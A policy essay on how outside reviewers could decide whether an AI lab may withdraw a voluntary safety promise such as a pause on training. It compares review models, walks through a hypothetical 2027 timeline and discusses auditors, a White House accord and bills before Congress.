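The procedure also needs a rule for what happens if the reviewers miss their deadline. If the promise continues until they finish, slow reviewers can keep the lab bound indefinitely. But the lab has a reason to stall if the promise ends on the deadline. A reasonable compromise is to let the promise end on the deadline, but extend the deadline by however long the lab takes to produce documents.

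Reviewers should be able to release the lab from part of a promise, or make the release depend on a named event. They should publish their reasons, any dissent and the lab's reply, and put details that would help an attacker in a confidential annex. The House bill would require verifiers to send each report to the government and the lab at the same time, so the lab could not soften it first. Reviewers of promises could do something similar, after a short check for secrets.

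### Three models

A designer could put these choices together in at least three ways.

| | Approval by a court or attorney general | Standing expert panel named in the promise | Notice, waiting period and outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises covered | Those in a trust, a court order or a signed agreement | Those that name the panel | Those the lab marks as reviewable |
| Who may object | The attorney general and anyone with standing | Whoever the promise names | Anyone, with a right to an answer for some |
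| Who decides | A judge or official | Experts appointed in advance | The lab, after reviewers publish a ruling |
| Who pays | The public, sometimes with costs recovered from the lab | The lab, through a fee fixed in advance | A common fund that the labs pay into |
| Evidence | Whatever the judge or official can compel | Whatever the contract lets the panel see | Whatever the lab has agreed to hand over |
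| Burden of proof | On the lab | On the lab | On the lab |
| Standard of review | A judge decides the facts afresh; an attorney general may bargain | Whatever the promise says | Afresh on the facts, with more room for the lab on its response |
| Does the promise bind meanwhile? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a fixed period |
| Deadline | Usually none | Weeks, if the promise sets one | Twelve weeks |
| Remedy | Court orders and penalties | A lawsuit by whoever holds the contract | Further delay and bad publicity |
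| Publication | A judgment, but an attorney general may give no reasons | Only if the promise requires it | Always |

A court has by far the strongest powers, but it cannot rule on a voluntary policy unless a law or an agreement gives it authority. A lab can create that authority by signing an agreement, as OpenAI did in its memorandum with California. But a court can take years to rule, as one did over the Buck Trust, and few judges could assess a technical claim without expert help.

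An attorney general can act faster than a court but is less neutral. Rob Bonta is now suing OpenAI, so if the company asked him to release it from part of the memorandum, he would be ruling on a request from his opponent.

Federal officials would face similar doubts. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the Trump administration's use of export controls against Anthropic is an implicit threat to other developers, and that a program is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies that refuse. A lab that had quarreled with the administration might fear being unfairly refused release, while a friendly one might win it too easily. Secrecy is another problem. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that, as of August 2026, the White House had no plans to publish the framework it would use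 to vet new models. If officials judged a lab's claim by a secret test, outsiders couldn't tell whether they had applied it fairly.

A standing panel could be quick, expert and free of any stake in the answer. Its main weakness is that the parties who create it can usually agree to do without it, as OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have done with theirs. A public pledge has no counterparty like Microsoft to insist on a ruling, so the lab would have to sign a contract with a party, such as a nonprofit or a large customer, that could sue if the lab ignored the panel. The panel might also wait years for its first claim, and its members might take other work from the lab in the meantime.

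Notice and outside review has the weakest remedy, because the lab makes the final decision, but a lab could adopt it within weeks, without a legislature or a contract partner. California's SB 53 might give it some legal force. If a lab put the procedure in its official framework under that law and then dropped a marked promise without following it, the lab would arguably have violated its own framework and could face a fine. The procedure would also have to cover changes to itself, because otherwise the lab could delete it first. No court has ruled on an arrangement like this.

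### A pause commitment under notice and review

Suppose that in 2025 Lab A promised not to train or release any model that could do most AI research by itself until its security could keep out state-backed hackers. It marked the promise as reviewable. In 2027 it decides to drop the promise because its main rivals, Lab B and Lab C, will not match it. The steps resemble those in the Vienna Convention, but the deadlines are shorter and the reviewers must publish their reasons:

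- **1 March 2027.** Lab A publishes a notice that identifies the promise, the change it relies on and any smaller changes it rejected. The fund's administrator draws three reviewers.
- **8 March.** Lab A gives them its evidence.
- **22 March.** The period for objections ends.
- **19 April.** The reviewers send Lab A their draft findings of fact. It has one week to point out errors and secrets.
- **10 May.** They publish their ruling.
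- **24 May.** If the ruling is favorable, the promise ends.

If the reviewers reject the claim, the promise remains binding for another twelve weeks, until 16 August. Lab A may then drop it only if its board votes to and publishes a reply to the ruling. Lab A can still overrule the reviewers, so this isn't neutral adjudication. But the directors would have to put their names to a decision that three independent reviewers had called unjustified, and opponents would have had more than five months to organize.

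The timetable is tight but not absurd, since the lawyers in *Akorn* prepared for a full trial in about the same time.

Lab A's notice contains five separate claims, and the reviewers can check some of them much better than others.

| Lab A's claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | What reviewers could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rivals' models are as capable as its own | Lab B scores almost as well on public tests | Test scores may overstate what a model can do in real research | They could run longer tests on released models and ask rivals about unreleased ones |
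| Its rivals will not pause | Neither rival has promised to, and Lab C's chief executive has ruled it out | Both have delayed models over safety before | They could read policies and ask for written answers, but could not verify intentions |
| It did not expect this in 2025 | Its directors hoped for a law that would bind everyone | Lab B was already a close competitor | They could read the board papers from 2025 |
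| Pausing alone would achieve little | Customers could switch to Lab B | A pause might persuade Lab C or the government to act | They could compare the models, but the political effect would be a matter of judgment |
| No smaller change would be enough | The promised security is two years away | Lab A could drop only the limit on release | They could examine the security plan and interview the engineers |

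Suppose first that the change has already happened. On 8 February Lab B released a model that does most AI research by itself, and it has weak security. The reviewers test the model and confirm what it can do. They find that Lab A expected competition in 2025 but had good reason to think a law would come first.

The reviewers could still refuse to free Lab A from its whole promise. Lab A's limit on releasing models now achieves much less, because anyone can use Lab B's. But its limit on training still matters, because Lab A's next model would be more capable than Lab B's and its theft would add to the danger. The reviewers might therefore end the limit on releasing models of roughly Lab B's level and keep the limit on training stronger ones.

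### When the change is only a prediction

Suppose that no lab has a model that can do most AI research by itself, but Lab A predicts that Lab B will release one within a year. Anthropic's central argument in February 2026 was a prediction of this sort. Reviewers can check the evidence behind the forecast, such as Lab B's computing power and recent progress, but not whether it will come true.

A refusal would be safe but unhelpful, since Lab A might be right. The reviewers could instead grant Lab A's request conditionally. Lab A's limit on releasing models would end once Lab B released a model that passed a named test without certain safeguards, and the reviewers would have two weeks to confirm this.

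Suppose the reviewers think there is a 70% chance that Lab A's prediction is correct. If they release Lab A from its promise immediately, there is a 30% chance that the promise ends for no good reason. If they make the release conditional, there is a 70% chance that they delay Lab A by two weeks. The conditional release is better if wrongly ending the promise is more than about 4.7 times as bad as a week's delay. If the reviewers were 95% sure, wrongly ending the promise would have to be more than 38 times as bad as a week's delay, so Lab A would have a much stronger case for immediate release.

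Reviewers should also consider whether releasing Lab A from its promise would help its prediction come true, since Lab B or Lab C could cite the withdrawal as a reason not to pause. To test this, reviewers could ask each rival, separately and in confidence, whether it would pause if the others did. If Lab B says in writing that it would not pause regardless of what the others did, reviewers have evidence of its present position. If Lab B says it might pause, Lab A's claim is much weaker.

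Lab A could fairly complain that it can't plan around a conditional release, since a data center may take years to build. The reviewers could let it buy computers and hire staff while still holding it to its promise not to train the model. But once Lab A had spent the money, it would be under more pressure to train.

### An emergency route

Twelve weeks is too long if people are in immediate danger. Suppose on 5 April, halfway through the review, criminals are using Lab B's model to attack hospitals. Lab A says that one of its unreleased models could quickly find and fix the hospitals' security weaknesses. An emergency rule could require one of the three reviewers to answer within 72 hours. By 8 April, the reviewer might let Lab A share the model with a few hospitals and government defenders, but not with the public. The permission would end 45 days later, on 23 May, unless all three reviewers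 renewed it based on new evidence.

The FRONTIER Act contains a similar timetable for the reverse situation, in which the government wants to stop a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July text from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the government would have to justify it at an expedited hearing. The government bears that burden because it is restricting a company. A lab that wants an emergency exception to its own promise should have to justify the exception.

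If even 72 hours would be too long, the lab could act first and face a full review afterwards, but only if it could reverse what it did. For example, it could give a hospital access to a model, which it can later withdraw, but it couldn't release a model for download, because it can't recall the copies. A competitor's product launch should never count as an emergency. The lab should also disclose each use of this exception within a week, so that outsiders would notice if it was used too often. A lab should not need permission to make a promise stricter.

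### Who could do the work now

Few organizations could do this work today. When Anthropic introduced outside review of its risk reports, it noted that there were "no well-established organizations or procedures" for such review. Reviewing withdrawn promises would be even newer. METR is probably the strongest candidate on technical skill. According to Mowshowitz, it has questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. A reviewer of promises would often need to do the same, accepting a lab's conclusion without accepting its argument. But if METR and two or three similar groups reviewed every claim, choosing among them at random would add little independence.

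The shortage would be less serious if the reviewers didn't all have to be AI experts. Testing Lab B's model takes rare skills, but a retired judge could read Lab A's old board papers, and an economist could assess what its competitors were likely to do. A panel of these three would need only one specialist in testing advanced models.

Recent proposals would try to create more auditors. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, expects the act to attract former engineers from the big labs, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes. Some of those engineers will still own shares in their old employers, which they would have to sell to be neutral. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that third-party audits and other requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend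 on prerequisites the proposal leaves unstated.

The FRONTIER Act's rules for verifiers would also need adjusting for this job. Under the July text, a verifier would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That is sensible for safety checks, but a verifier with no penalty for being too strict would tend to refuse every request for release from a promise. The fund's administrator could check a few years later whether the changes that labs predicted had happened, and remove reviewers who were often wrong in either direction.

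A government institute that tests several labs' models could tell a reviewer whether any of them had passed a threshold, without the labs exchanging secrets. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The labs would probably have to agree to let CAISI share their results with a reviewer. CAISI would be better suited to providing evidence than to ruling on a lab's claim, because it answers to an administration with its own interests in the industry.

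### What the White House accord's auditors will examine

Six companies will soon have outside auditors of some kind. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed a two-page accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
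2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord gave no dates, but the companies and the White House agreed on some in early December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its controls and aim to have its board committee meet. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

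The auditors' job does not cover withdrawn promises. The White House described it as monitoring "model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor might discover a broken promise if a control the lab had promised was missing or didn't work. But if Lab A withdrew its pause commitment before the auditor arrived, the auditor could find that all the remaining controls worked well and never consider whether Lab A had been entitled to withdraw the commitment.

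The auditors will also lack some of the features of a neutral judge. Each company hires its own, and the accord gives auditors no power to block a company's actions. The accord is itself a promise that a signatory could abandon by claiming that circumstances had changed. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. Still, by early 2027 six outside teams should have begun learning how these companies work, and some of their members could later join a list of reviewers. Without any new law, a company could also add a paragraph to its auditor's contract to cover changes to its safety policies.

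### What the bills before Congress would reach

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI before it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), but none is law.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, would require a large developer to follow its own published framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. An independent auditor would report every year on any material departures from the framework and the reasons for them. If Lab A's framework included its pause commitment and the lab trained a forbidden model for 90 days, it could owe $90 million, and the auditor would have to explain why the lab broke its promise.

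The July text does much less about withdrawn promises. If Lab A deleted the commitment first, it would only have to publish a justification within 30 days, much as it already must under California's SB 53. A verifier would assess the new framework at least every six months and might find it inadequate without the pause. But the verifier would decide whether the framework was now good enough, not whether events had released Lab A from its promise. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July text, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", which is accurate in this respect.

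The U.S. House of Representatives bill would need only a small change to fill this gap. It could require a developer to publish its justification 90 days before a material change instead of up to 30 days after it, and require the developer's verifier, who already has access to unredacted records, to report on whether the evidence supports that justification. The Commerce Department might be able to do part of this without an amendment. Under the July text, a framework must explain what would prompt the developer to update it, and the department would set minimum requirements for that explanation. Those requirements could arguably include a notice period for any change that removes a safeguard.

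The other two bills would mostly replace promises with rules. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Both would have officials decide whether a model is safe enough, so whether a lab had kept its promises would not determine whether it passed.

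The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering a pause commitment. It would let CAISI require companies to specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and keep to them. A lab that wanted a looser limit would presumably need prior approval from CAISI, a government agency. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Lab A gave notice on 1 March 2027 and the bill passed that day, the lab could still finish the twelve-week review, ignore an unfavorable ruling and train its model more than a year before those measures took effect.
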